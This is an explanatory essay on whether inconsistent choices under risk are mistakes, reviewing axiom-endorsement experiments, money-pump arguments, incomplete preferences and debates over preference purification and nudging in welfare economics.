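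Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment in 2024 with 147 people and real money. At first 60 people violated the axiom and 87 obeyed it. Each person then read the argument against their own choice. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 violators (53%) to obey the axiom, and Allais's led 33 of the other 87 people (38%) to violate it. These switches nearly cancelled out, leaving 61 violators. Nobody read both arguments, so we don't know how many of the people who switched would have changed their minds again after reading the other one.

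The kind of violation did change. Before the arguments, violators split about evenly between the Allais pattern (A and D) and its opposite (B and C). Afterwards, 50 of the 61 showed the Allais pattern. Humphrey and Kruse know of no argument for choosing B and C, and most people who started with that pattern gave it up. So some violations of the axiom look like slips, while others persist after reflection or even result from it.

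### Letting a rule choose

These experiments asked people about one axiom in one pair of questions. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, instead asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which general rules they wanted their choices to follow. Diagrams showed each rule, using coloured circles for unknown lotteries that paid between $0 and $30. For example, if someone had chosen the first lottery over the second and the second over the third, the transitivity rule would choose the first over the third for them. Participants could let the rule make that last choice or make it themselves.

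Six of the rules were axioms. Besides transitivity and independence, they were:

- Dominance: take the lottery that gives at least as good a chance of beating any given amount.
- Irrelevant alternatives: if you choose a lottery from a set of three, also choose it when one of the others is gone.
- Branch independence: if two lotteries share a part, replacing that part in both should not change your choice.
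- Consistency: if you choose one lottery over another, do so every time.

Another six rules were the opposites of these, and six were meaningless. Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many from earlier experiments in which people had violated the axioms. Finally, they saw each case in which their choices conflicted with a rule they had endorsed. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions could determine what they were paid.

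In the table, the last three columns show what people did about each conflict. A few conflicts ended in other ways.

| Axiom | Endorsed it | Endorsers who violated it | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
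| Branch independence | 82% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |

In 47% of the 468 conflicts, people changed their choices to fit the axiom, and in 13% they dropped the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as choices that people themselves regarded as mistakes. People who had endorsed an axiom violated it no less often than people who had not endorsed it (30% versus 24% of the time).

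One conflict over irrelevant alternatives is a clear example of a mistake. A participant who is offered a 20% chance of $10, a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7 takes the 20% chance of $10. When only the first two are on offer, the same person takes the 40% chance of $6. The 20% chance of $7 is a worse version of the 20% chance of $10, but its presence makes the $10 lottery look good. It is hard to think of a reason to let it matter, and most people who saw that it had affected them changed their choices.

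For independence, the axiom violated in the Allais paradox, people changed their choices in only about a third of the conflicts between their choices and the axiom. Even that figure may overstate the axiom's appeal, because some people may have followed whatever rule was on the screen. When Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter version online with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit the opposite rule just as often. People who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the axiom (36% against 17%), whereas those who scored above average did the two about equally often. If people came to accept independence by thinking hard enough, one would expect the higher scorers to favor changing their choices more strongly than the lower scorers did.

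### Repeating the test axiom by axiom

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. They tested whether people were more likely to change their choices to fit an axiom than to fit its opposite, and found a statistically clear difference only for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. There are too few data to tell for the consistency axiom, because only 5% of participants had endorsed its opposite.

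They then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. On average, participants who had endorsed the axiom and violated it corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The difference is statistically significant, but in the laboratory the figures had been 71% and 17%. Online, 78% of people endorsed the axiom and 51% endorsed its opposite, so many must have endorsed both. This suggests that many had not understood the rules or were not paying attention, in which case we can learn little about their values from their endorsements or their failure to revise.

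Bayle and colleagues conclude that violations of independence are better understood as rejections of the axiom than as mistakes. They note that this agrees with Slovic and Tversky and with Humphrey and Kruse, who got similar results in a second study in 2025. But they also suggest that people may fail to notice violations of the more complicated axioms, and someone who can't see that a choice violates independence hasn't rejected it. In the laboratory data, people dropped the axiom in only 16% of conflicts, and the most common response was to do nothing. Nielsen and Rehbeck found signs that tiredness was part of the reason, since people left more conflicts alone towards the end of the session.

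### Showing people a reason to disagree

The rules in these experiments came without any hint of why someone might want to break them. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed this for 237 people at the University of Bonn. They dropped the opposite and meaningless rules, called the axioms "choice assistants", and displayed the lotteries so that participants could see what they would miss by choosing one over the other. One question looked roughly like this:

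| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 62% chance of at least €9 and the second only 58%, so the dominance axiom requires choosing the first. But someone who chooses the first may get nothing and know that the second would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret might choose the second on purpose.

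At the end, participants reviewed all their decisions, including those that involved no conflict. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and choosing in line with it, and intentional if the person ended up not endorsing the axiom and still violating it. By this standard, about 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. The share was 45% for dominance, 73% for transitivity, 75% for consistency (here meaning that two lotteries with the same odds and prizes are interchangeable) and 91% for branch independence.

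Much of the disagreement between Herweg and colleagues and Nielsen and Rehbeck arises because they counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had initially endorsed an axiom. When Herweg and colleagues did the same, the shares of violations classified as intentional fell to 13%, 43%, 45% and 63%. Including the others is reasonable, since someone who never accepted an axiom and keeps violating it may well be doing so on purpose. But people's declining to let a rule choose for them is weak evidence that they reject it because, as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to hand over the decision. About 71% of the violations classified as intentional came from people who had declined the axiom at the start and did not change their minds, so many of these people may just have left their first answers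 alone.

Herweg and colleagues could classify fewer than half of their participants. Of those, they report that 52% violated axioms intentionally, 24% made mistakes and 24% never violated an axiom. The intentional violators were therefore about 23% of all participants.

For dominance, the way the lotteries were displayed probably mattered more than regret. In the main experiment, 52% of people violated the axiom at least once. Another 112 people saw each lottery's prizes listed in order with their chances, and none violated it. This result and the low share of intentional violations among people who had endorsed dominance suggest that most of the violations happened because the better lottery was hard to spot.

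### Rules against cases

People may also revise their choices because they think the experimenter wants them to. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to prevent this by using neutral wording and by confronting participants with rules they had endorsed themselves, so that they were in effect following their own advice. Participants rarely endorsed the opposite rules, which shows that they did not simply accept every rule they were shown.

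The economists Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball object that stating an axiom as a simple rule, with no reasons against it, still pushes people towards it. The absurd rules may also have made the sensible ones look better by comparison. Branch independence had 82% support when it appeared alongside the absurd rules and 40% in Herweg and colleagues' experiment, which didn't include them, although the two experiments also explained the rules differently. In their own study, Benjamin and colleagues asked people about investing for retirement, presented the same choice in different ways, and pointed out where the answers were inconsistent, without ever stating an axiom. On average, people revised their answers towards what the independence axiom requires. So people move somewhat towards the axiom even when nobody recommends it, although pointing out inconsistent answers may itself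 suggest that the answers should be consistent.

Even without any such pressure, we would have to decide whether endorsing a rule in the abstract should count for more than a choice in a particular case. Nielsen and Rehbeck give the most weight to what people decide at the end, when they can see both the rule and the case. That is sensible, but it doesn't give the rule priority. Someone who accepts "always keep your promises" and then meets a case where keeping a trivial promise would lead to a death has learned something about the rule. Similarly, a person may like independence when it applies to coloured circles but reconsider when following it means giving up either a guaranteed fortune or a much bigger prize. The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler go further and argue that people can keep both a rule and a choice that conflicts with it, sometimes following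 one and sometimes the other.

A person's endorsement of a principle deserves more weight if they understand what the principle requires in the case at hand and have heard the reasons against it. When people correct choices that were swayed by the $7 decoy, they come close to meeting that condition, because nobody has a good reason to be swayed by a worse option. Corrections of the Allais choices mostly don't meet it, because the participants who revised them in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment had heard no argument for keeping them.

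### Tests for mistakes that disagree

Bernheim and colleagues compared three other tests for mistakes, none of which asks people to endorse anything. They call a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information, knew fully what the person cares about and could optimise perfectly would have chosen differently. They applied all three tests to the 999 people in their main experiment, who chose between bags of tickets both with and without risk. They wanted to know whether improvable choices explain why people are cautious about small gambles, and why they become less cautious when all the chances of winning shrink (the common-ratio effect).

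In the first test, participants filled in a table of each option's prizes and chances to show whether they understood the options. When one option was a sure amount, those who filled in the table correctly chose it 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who made errors. The common-ratio effect was also larger among people who understood the options, so by this test, misunderstanding explains neither the preference for sure amounts nor the common-ratio effect.

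The second test is how confident people say they are in their choices. When confidence was below 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, participants took the sure amount 43% of the time, and the common-ratio effect reversed. Otherwise they took the sure amount 78% of the time. This test therefore gives reason to suspect that the risky choices are mistakes, rather than the cautious ones.

The third test, which Oprea used, is to look for the same patterns in tasks without risk. In those tasks, people picked the option that needed no arithmetic 64% of the time, although it was better only half the time, and the common-ratio pattern was nearly as large as with real risk. By this test, the cautious choices are the ones that may be mistakes.

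An economist who corrected people's choices would therefore leave most of their cautious choices alone going by the first test, make them more cautious going by the second, and make them bolder going by the third. Each test has a known weakness. The first missed about a quarter of the plain errors in the riskless tasks. In the second, low confidence often means only that a gamble might turn out badly, or that the person finds the two options about equally good. The third fails when people mistake the riskless tasks for risky ones, as some did.

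The definition of an improvable choice also assumes that the person has definite objectives that the planner can know. Bernheim and colleagues allow that people may have "fuzzy" preferences, and someone with such preferences can report low confidence without having made a mistake. Economists who try to remove mistakes and recover people's underlying preferences, a project known as preference purification, must first choose a test for mistakes, and the test they choose can determine whether people appear cautious or bold.

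### Charging Franz for his cycle

Some philosophers and economists think we don't need to ask people whether they want to be coherent, because incoherent people can be made to lose money and get nothing in return. In 1955, Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published an argument of this kind, now called a money pump.

Suppose Franz prefers cappuccino to tea, tea to juice and juice to cappuccino, and each preference is strong enough that he would pay 10 cents to act on it. He starts with a juice, and a trader makes him three offers:

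1. Franz pays 10 cents to swap the juice for tea.
2. He pays 10 cents to swap the tea for cappuccino.
3. He pays 10 cents to swap the cappuccino for juice.

Franz now has the juice he started with and 30 cents less. If his preferences stay the same, the trader can start again, and after ten rounds Franz has lost $3. He was glad to make every trade, but he clearly prefers juice and $3 to juice alone.

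A similar argument applies to the Allais choices. Suppose someone holds gamble C and pays a small fee to swap it for D. If one of the first 89 balls is drawn, both gambles pay nothing and they have lost the fee. Otherwise, they learn only that the ball is one of the last eleven, and can choose again between 100 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of 500 million. If, like Savage, they prefer the certain 100 million, they pay a second fee to swap back. Whichever ball is drawn, they end up with what C would have paid, minus any fees they paid.

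### Seeing the trader coming

Franz loses money because he takes each offer without thinking about the next. If he knows that the trader will make the same three offers and will leave as soon as he refuses one, he can work backwards. Once he holds the cappuccino, he will pay to swap it for juice, so accepting the second offer would leave him with juice and 30 cents less. He would rather stop with tea and 10 cents less. He therefore accepts the first offer and refuses the second, having paid 10 cents for a drink he prefers to the one he had. The Allais chooser can also avoid the loss by not paying for a swap that they expect to reverse.

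The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2020 with a money pump that works on people who plan ahead. Franz now starts with a cappuccino. The trader tells him that for 10 cents he can keep it and be left in peace. If he doesn't pay, the trader will offer to swap it for tea free of charge, and if he refuses that, to swap it for juice free of charge. Again Franz works backwards:

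- At the last offer he would take the juice, since he prefers it to cappuccino.
- At the offer before, he is really choosing between tea and ending up with juice, so he would take the tea.
- At the start, he is really choosing between tea and a cappuccino that costs 10 cents, so he pays.

He could have kept the cappuccino for nothing by refusing every offer. This time he loses because he correctly predicts his own choices.

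A defender of Franz can say that he should plan to refuse every offer and stick to the plan, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. This saves the 10 cents, but only if Franz turns down juice at the last offer, when he prefers juice to the cappuccino in his hand. Supporters of the money pump reply that he has then stopped acting on one of the preferences in his cycle, which is what they wanted him to do. If preferences are just dispositions to choose, it is doubtful that he still has that preference. If they are judgements about what is better, he can keep all three and not act on one of them, so resolute choice is a real alternative to changing his mind.

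Few people ever meet such a trader, and anyone who does can walk away. Most defenders of the argument would accept this. They treat the loss as a symptom of preferences that cannot all guide a person well, much as a contradiction is a fault in someone's beliefs even if nobody exploits it. The argument then depends less on unlikely traders but more on people's own views, because if the objection is that Franz's preferences conflict, rather than that he will lose money, it matters whether the conflict bothers him.

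### People who can't rank two options

Money pumps are a stronger argument against cyclic preferences than against incomplete ones. A person's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, they neither prefer one nor find the two equally good. Suppose Ines has an offer of a teaching job with a $500 bonus. She prefers it to the same job without the bonus, but she can't rank either version against a nursing job. She might give up the teaching job with the bonus for the nursing job, then give up the nursing job for the teaching job without the bonus, and so lose $500 for nothing.

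But her preferences don't force her to do this. She can follow a rule of never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has turned down the teaching job with the bonus, she would refuse the same job without it. She can still take the nursing job, and she avoids the loss without ranking the two careers.

This reply matters in AI research because some researchers have argued, often citing "coherence theorems", that any capable agent will behave like an expected utility maximiser, since otherwise it would accept needless losses. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, among others, answers that no theorem shows this, because an agent with incomplete preferences can follow a rule like Ines's. The cited theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, assume complete preferences and do not cover what happens to an agent without them.

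Defenders of completeness object that the rule makes Ines's choice depend on the past. If she had never heard of the bonus, she could choose either nursing or teaching without the bonus. It seems odd that an offer she can no longer accept should restrict her choice. Gustafsson, for example, holds that a rational choice should depend only on what is still possible. Defenders also argue that once Ines has turned down the bonus, she acts just like someone who ranks nursing above teaching without it, so her behaviour no longer shows a gap in her preferences.

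The second point is right about that choice, but it does not show that she had a ranking before it. If she had first turned down a nursing job with a bonus, the same rule would have stopped her from taking the nursing job without it. An observer who fitted a complete ranking to her choices would therefore infer a different ranking depending on which offer came first. As for the first point, people often take the past into account, for example when they keep a promise or finish a course they have started, and it isn't obvious that this is irrational. Requiring people to look only forward is a further premise, about as controversial as completeness.

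Satisfying the axioms doesn't guarantee good choices either. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* argues that someone can obey all of Savage's axioms and still choose an option that is worse than another whatever happens. This can occur when there are infinitely many possibilities. The axioms permit a person to think that some positive whole number will come up while giving each number a probability of zero. Suppose a ticket is worth 1/n units of utility if the number n comes up. The ticket is always worth something, but the probability that it is worth more than any given amount, however small, is zero. Its expected utility is therefore zero, the same as having no ticket, so the person may turn it down. People won't face this choice in everyday life, but it undermines the claim that the axioms are exactly what one needs to avoid choosing options that are sure to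 be worse.

### Which preference to give up

Even if Franz accepts that his cycle is a fault, the money pump doesn't tell him how to repair it. He can break the cycle by reversing any one of his three preferences:

| Preference he reverses | Ranking he ends up with |
|---|---|
| Juice over cappuccino | Cappuccino, tea, juice |
| Cappuccino over tea | Tea, juice, cappuccino |
| Tea over juice | Juice, cappuccino, tea |

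Each repair to Franz's preferences protects him equally well from the trader, but each puts a different drink first. So an assistant that knew only that Franz should be coherent couldn't tell which drink to bring him.

Savage faced the same problem. He could have satisfied his axiom by keeping D and switching from A to B, which would have made him bolder instead of more cautious. He kept A and gave up D because, when he thought about the eleven tickets that mattered, he found that he wanted the certain prize. The axiom required him to change one of his choices, but he decided which one by his attitude to those tickets. Someone with a greater appetite for risk could have reasoned the same way and ended up with B and D.

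Defenders can reply that the argument was only meant to make people reconsider, and that people usually have some basis for deciding what to change. Suppose Franz would pay a dollar to have cappuccino instead of tea, a dollar to have tea instead of juice, and only 10 cents to have juice instead of cappuccino. It seems natural for him to give up the weakest preference. That is good advice if the amounts measure how much he cares. But the prices people give can conflict with their choices and shift when they see irrelevant numbers, so the amounts may need correcting too. Researchers could instead record which choice people change when they see a conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not analyse whether revisions made people more or less cautious, because they had picked their questions to provoke violations rather than to represent ordinary decisions. Until someone does that analysis, an economist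 who knows that people want to obey an axiom will often not know which of their choices to correct.

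## Judging welfare when choices are inconsistent

Joe eats lunch in a cafeteria that sells cake and fruit. He takes whichever is at the front of the counter, and he would pay up to 50 cents extra to have it instead of the other. He says he doesn't care where the food stands, and its position doesn't change its taste or its effect on his health. The usual welfare test counts whatever a person chooses as better for them, so it implies both that cake is better for Joe than fruit and that fruit is better for him than cake.

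Asking Joe to be consistent doesn't settle which is better for him, because he could be consistent by always taking cake or by always taking fruit. The same problem arises in experiments. In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money. They gave other students the mug and asked at what prices they would sell it. Everyone could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. Already owning a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

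### Nudges and preference purification

The cafeteria example comes from Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used it in 2003 to defend what they call libertarian paternalism. The manager has to put something at the front. If the layout affects what customers choose, there may be nothing they would choose regardless of layout that the manager could simply provide. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that the manager should pick the layout that makes customers best off. A nudge, as they call this kind of intervention, steers people without removing options or making them much more expensive.

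Sunstein and Thaler's stated aim is to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate has a different aim, because the parent overrules what the child really wants. But Joe's judgement seems to change with the layout. They therefore look to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Reconstructing these choices is a form of preference purification.

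It is sometimes easy to judge which option is better for someone. In some energy markets, companies sell the same gas or electricity under complicated tariffs, and many customers fail to pick the cheapest. We can safely assume that they would rather pay less for the same thing, so their choices are mistakes. We can rank tariffs by price without relying on anyone's judgement, but we have no comparable way to rank cake and fruit.

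Economists who want to purify preferences in harder cases usually assume that a person has stable preferences and that some psychological process distorts them. In a model by Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, for example, people give too much weight to whatever stands out. Here is a simplified version for Joe:

value of a dish = pleasure + w × health benefit.

Suppose cake gives 6 units of pleasure and no health benefit, while fruit gives 2 units of pleasure and 4 of health. Fruit is then better whenever w, the weight on health relative to pleasure, is above 1. Suppose an economist infers from Joe's choices that w is 0.4 when cake is in front and 2 when fruit is in front.

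If the two layouts shift w from its true value by equal amounts in opposite directions, the true value is the average of 0.4 and 2, or 1.2. Fruit is then worth 6.8 and cake 6, so fruit is better. If one layout multiplies the true value by some factor and the other divides it by the same factor, the true value is √(0.4 × 2), or about 0.89. Fruit is then worth about 5.6, so cake is better. Both assumptions fit all of Joe's lunches, so the economist's choice between them determines which dish counts as Joe's true preference.

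Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a similar correction for risky choices in 2001. They imagine a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor would fit prospect theory to the answers, remove the estimated distortion of probabilities and the extra weight on losses, and choose the treatment with the highest expected utility. This method is practical, but if the patient gave losses extra weight on purpose, it would remove part of what the patient wanted.

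### The inner rational agent

The best-known critique of purification comes from Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), who restate it in *‘On the Econ within’*. ("Econ" is Sunstein and Thaler's name for the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks.) They argue that economists who purify preferences proceed as if each person were an inner rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The shell may give the agent poor information or fail to carry out its decisions, and purification tries to recover what the agent wanted. Infante and colleagues don't suggest that anyone believes in such an agent literally. Applied to Joe, their argument is this:

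1. Economists use purification when a choice depends on something that has little bearing on the person's interests, such as the layout of a counter.
2. They judge Joe's welfare by what he would prefer if he made no errors of attention, information, reasoning or self-control.
3. They regard this preference as Joe's own judgement, rather than a fact about his health or happiness.
4. They assume that it is context-independent, meaning that it stays the same whichever dish is in front.
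5. They therefore have to assume that reasoning without error would lead Joe to a context-independent judgement about cake and fruit.
6. There is no general reason to believe this.

Premise 6 is the controversial one, and Infante and colleagues defend it partly on psychological grounds. To explain Joe's lunches, a psychologist needs to know how the layout affects his attention and how attention affects the weight he gives to pleasure and health. In the simplified model, the weights 0.4 and 2 fully explain his choices, so calling some other weight the correct one adds nothing to the explanation.

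Slow, deliberate thinking, which psychologists often call System 2, may never have needed to rank every pair of options by itself. It evolved later than fast, automatic System 1, and much of its work seems to be helping System 1 with difficult problems. This is a reason to doubt that System 2 is the inner agent and System 1 the shell.

The other support for premise 6 is a thought experiment about SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. He could calculate which to choose if some formula gave the correct trade-off between the two, but nobody has shown that such a formula exists. Without one, his reasoning may not settle which to choose. He would still feel drawn to whichever dish is in front, as Joe does, and it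 is hard to see what error he would make by taking it.

A defender of purification could reply that a rational person must settle on one ranking, so SuperReasoner would have to pick one, perhaps arbitrarily. But we could not know which he would pick, and we would have no reason to call his arbitrary ranking Joe's.

*The precision fallacy* (Thoma 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the inner agent. Thoma suggests that purified preferences are better seen as the ones a person ought to have, given their desires and commitments. Thoma also grants, for the sake of argument, that everyone ought to have coherent preferences. Even then, it doesn't follow that an economist can measure Joe's welfare with one coherent ranking. Joe ought to settle on a ranking, but it's possible that neither the axioms nor his desires determine which one. Until he does, it may be indeterminate which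 dish is better for him.

A manager who believes that Joe truly prefers fruit may intervene needlessly, since switching between cake and fruit may do Joe no harm. The manager may also rely on their own values to decide what Joe prefers. Thoma observes that discussions of nudging tend to presume that people really prefer the healthier option. There may be good reasons to favour health, but a manager who acts on them is no longer just deferring to Joe. Putting fruit in front also doesn't make Joe's preferences more coherent, because he would go back to cake if the layout changed.

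In a passage quoted in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Sunstein calls it "psychologically fine" to think that people have prior preferences and fail to satisfy them because of bias or missing information. Sugden replies that this idea has no basis in psychology if it means that people have context-independent preferences that biases distort. Sunstein seems right about the energy customers, who would switch at once if someone showed them the cheapest tariff, but we would need more evidence to show that Joe is like them.

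### Joe in front of the mirror

Hausman offers some evidence of this kind. He agrees that people have no inner rational agent, but denies that purification needs one. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman concludes from these ordinary facts alone that health and appearance matter more to Joe than the pleasure of sweets, so he would prefer fruit if his flaws did not interfere.

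Infante and colleagues answer by adding detail to the story. In their version, Joe cares about his health, but he also values small pleasures and thinks that people can be too strict about their resolutions. In the cafeteria, hungry and looking at the cake, he decides to be spontaneous today. Later, no longer hungry, he notices his waistline in a mirror and regrets the cake. But if he had brought too little money for cake, he might equally have regretted, at the counter, having to eat fruit. Asking Joe which of these moods reflects his true self may not help, because his answer may also depend on his mood.

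There is some evidence that people's plans vary in this way. In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen offered workers free snacks, such as apples and chocolate bars, for delivery a week later. Among workers with the same delivery time, those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose just after lunch. So present hunger can influence people's choices even when the food is a week away.

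Hausman's reply could still be right about some people, and we could find out which. If Joe regrets eating cake both when he is hungry and when he is full, and never regrets eating fruit, we can reasonably conclude that he prefers fruit. If his regrets change with his surroundings as much as his choices do, they don't show which choice was the mistake. Hausman also suggests presenting people's options without bias to find out what they prefer. But as Infante and colleagues point out, people often choose one bet over another yet put a higher price on the one they rejected, and neither asking them to choose nor asking them to set prices is obviously biased.

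Even strong evidence that Joe prefers fruit would not show that the manager should nudge him. Hausman and the philosopher Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that steering people by anything other than reasons reduces their control over their own evaluations. On this view, economists may use purified preferences to measure Joe's welfare, but moving the cake to the back would reduce his control, while telling him how much sugar it contains would not.

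### Coherence without an inner agent

Another defence of purification uses a different meaning of "rational". Infante and colleagues describe procedural rationality, in which a preference is rational if it results from good reasoning. Structural rationality requires only that a person's attitudes fit together, however they were formed. Contradictory beliefs and cyclic preferences both violate it. Thoma cites Beck for applying this idea to welfare economics. On Beck's account, Joe's purified preferences are the ones he would have if he were structurally rational and his attitudes were otherwise as close as possible to his actual ones.

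This version of Joe need not exist inside him, so the account does not have to assume an inner agent. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy and believes both that this requires choosing fruit and that the choice is up to him. Structural rationality then requires him to intend to choose fruit. If he intends to choose cake instead, replacing that one intention can resolve the conflict, and his purified preference is for fruit.

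But we could also repair it with one change by dropping Joe's intention to stay healthy, which would make cake his purified preference. Beck breaks the tie with other evidence about welfare, such as the widely shared belief that health is good for people. This is sensible advice for a manager who has to act, but the tiebreaker comes from general beliefs about welfare, so the manager can't claim that Joe's own judgement settled the matter.

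The example also gives Joe the unusual belief that staying healthy requires him to refuse one particular slice of cake. If he thinks only that he should eat fruit on most days, taking cake today doesn't conflict with any of his other attitudes. His only fault is then that his choice changes with the layout, which he could fix equally well by always taking cake or by always taking fruit. Structural rationality explains what purified preferences could be, but it doesn't show that Joe has just one set of them.

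*Permissible preference purification* (2024) accepts that true preferences sometimes depend on context, but argues that economists can still judge welfare by them. To do so, economists have to find out why a particular choice depends on context, because the reason determines whether they may correct it.

In Joe's case, this is an improvement. If he takes cake because a pillar hides the fruit, and takes fruit whenever he sees it, he is choosing in ignorance, and the manager can safely move the fruit. If he likes both dishes and uses the layout to pick between them, there is nothing to correct. The case is harder if seeing the cake up close makes him imagine its taste more vividly. This could distort his judgement, or it could remind him of something he enjoys. Even if we knew this was the source of his choice, we would still have to decide whether vivid anticipation counts as an error.

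### Three conditions that cannot all hold

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents the difficulty as an impossibility result. It concerns principles that economists use to get from choices to welfare. Applied to Joe, three of them are roughly these:

- Individualism: cake can be better for Joe than fruit only if he would choose it over fruit in at least one context. If he would choose it in every context, it is better.
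- Context-independence: which dish is better for Joe is the same in every context.
- Consumer sovereignty: in each context, the dish Joe chooses is the better one for him.

If Joe always made the same choice, all three would be consistent with each other. But he chooses whichever food is in front, so consumer sovereignty implies that cake is better for him when cake is in front and fruit is better when fruit is in front. Context-independence rules this out, so an economist has to give up either consumer sovereignty or context-independence.

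Economists who purify preferences keep context-independence and give up consumer sovereignty. Individualism then offers little guidance. Joe chooses cake in one context and fruit in another, so both "cake is always better" and "fruit is always better" are compatible with individualism. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* argues that context-independence has limited justification when people's behaviour depends on context, and that there may therefore be no general way to infer true preferences from incoherent ones.

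The contradiction takes only a few lines to prove, and economists could avoid it by rejecting principles that were already doubtful. Individualism, for example, is more questionable than it looks, because it implies that if an addict would choose a drug in every context, the drug is better for them than going without. The result is useful mainly because economists must then say which principle they are giving up and why.

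Work published in 2025 develops this argument and compares several ways of inferring welfare from inconsistent choices. Economists have to use their own values to decide which features of a choice are relevant to a person's welfare. For example, an economist may assume that the layout doesn't matter to Joe, but Joe might enjoy taking whatever the cook has chosen to show off. The conclusion is that economists should defend these values openly and pay more attention to what makes a choice an error.

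It also proposes a weaker principle than consumer sovereignty, called consumer autonomy, which lets us defer to Joe's choice only if he knows about any irrelevant features that influence it. The manager could put up a sign saying that people tend to take whatever is in front. If Joe reads it, still takes the cake and doesn't mind having been influenced, we have a better reason to accept his choice. Awareness isn't enough, since Joe might know the display tempts him, wish it didn't and take the cake anyway. But the sign can help him without anyone first deciding which dish he truly prefers.

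An economist could also drop both context-independence and consumer sovereignty, and instead measure how people feel. Kahneman proposed adding up a person's pleasure and pain from moment to moment, which he called experienced utility. Suppose Joe enjoys cake at 8 points a minute for ten minutes and then feels sluggish, at −1 point a minute, for an hour. The total is 80 − 60 = 20. If he enjoys fruit at 3 points a minute for ten minutes and feels normal afterwards, the total is 30, so fruit is better for him.

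This gives a definite answer even if Joe's choices are completely inconsistent. But Joe may not accept its rule for adding up feelings. He may look back on the cake with great satisfaction and hardly remember feeling sluggish. Kahneman himself later thought that people's satisfaction with their lives as they remember them might matter more than the sum of their feelings from moment to moment.

### Leaving cake and fruit unranked

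In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare without finding a person's true preference. They call option x unambiguously better for a person than y if and only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. Joe sometimes chooses cake over fruit and sometimes fruit over cake, so neither is unambiguously better for him, and the manager can't use this criterion to decide which to put in front.

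The framework can still rank other options. If the cafeteria also sells a stale roll that Joe never takes when cake or fruit is available, both dishes are unambiguously better for him than the roll. The framework can also compare cake and fruit at different prices. Joe would pay at most 50 cents extra for the dish in front, so if fruit costs a dollar less than cake, he takes fruit in both layouts. Fruit with a dollar saved is therefore unambiguously better for him than cake, and for the same reason, cake with a dollar saved is better than fruit. The manager can't tell which dish is better for Joe, but knows that any difference is worth less than a dollar to him.

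These rankings never form a circle, as long as the person would choose something from any menu. Suppose cappuccino were unambiguously better than tea, tea than juice, and juice than cappuccino. Someone offered all three could never choose tea because cappuccino is available, juice because tea is available, or cappuccino because juice is available, so they would have to choose nothing. Franz has a cycle of preferences over these drinks, but if he takes tea when all three are on offer, cappuccino is not unambiguously better for him than tea, so the unambiguous rankings don't form a circle.

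The rule is very cautious. If Joe once takes the stale roll because the lights have failed and he thinks it is cake, the roll is no longer unambiguously worse than cake. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to discard choices made under conditions that impair a person's ability to notice options, process information or carry out decisions. Once Joe's mistaken choice is discarded, cake is again unambiguously better than the roll.

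We could also rank cake and fruit by discarding a frame. If we ignore the lunches with cake in front because a pillar hid the fruit, only Joe's choices of fruit remain, and fruit is unambiguously better. If we ignore the other lunches instead, cake is better. The ranking therefore depends entirely on which frames we judge misleading, and that judgment needs its own evidence, such as a test of whether Joe knew the fruit was there.

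Discarding frames doesn't help if Joe sees both dishes but pays more attention to the one in front. His attention is uneven in both layouts, so an economist who discarded one for that reason would have to discard the other, leaving nothing to compare. The manager could list both dishes on a menu, but one would have to come first and might get more attention.

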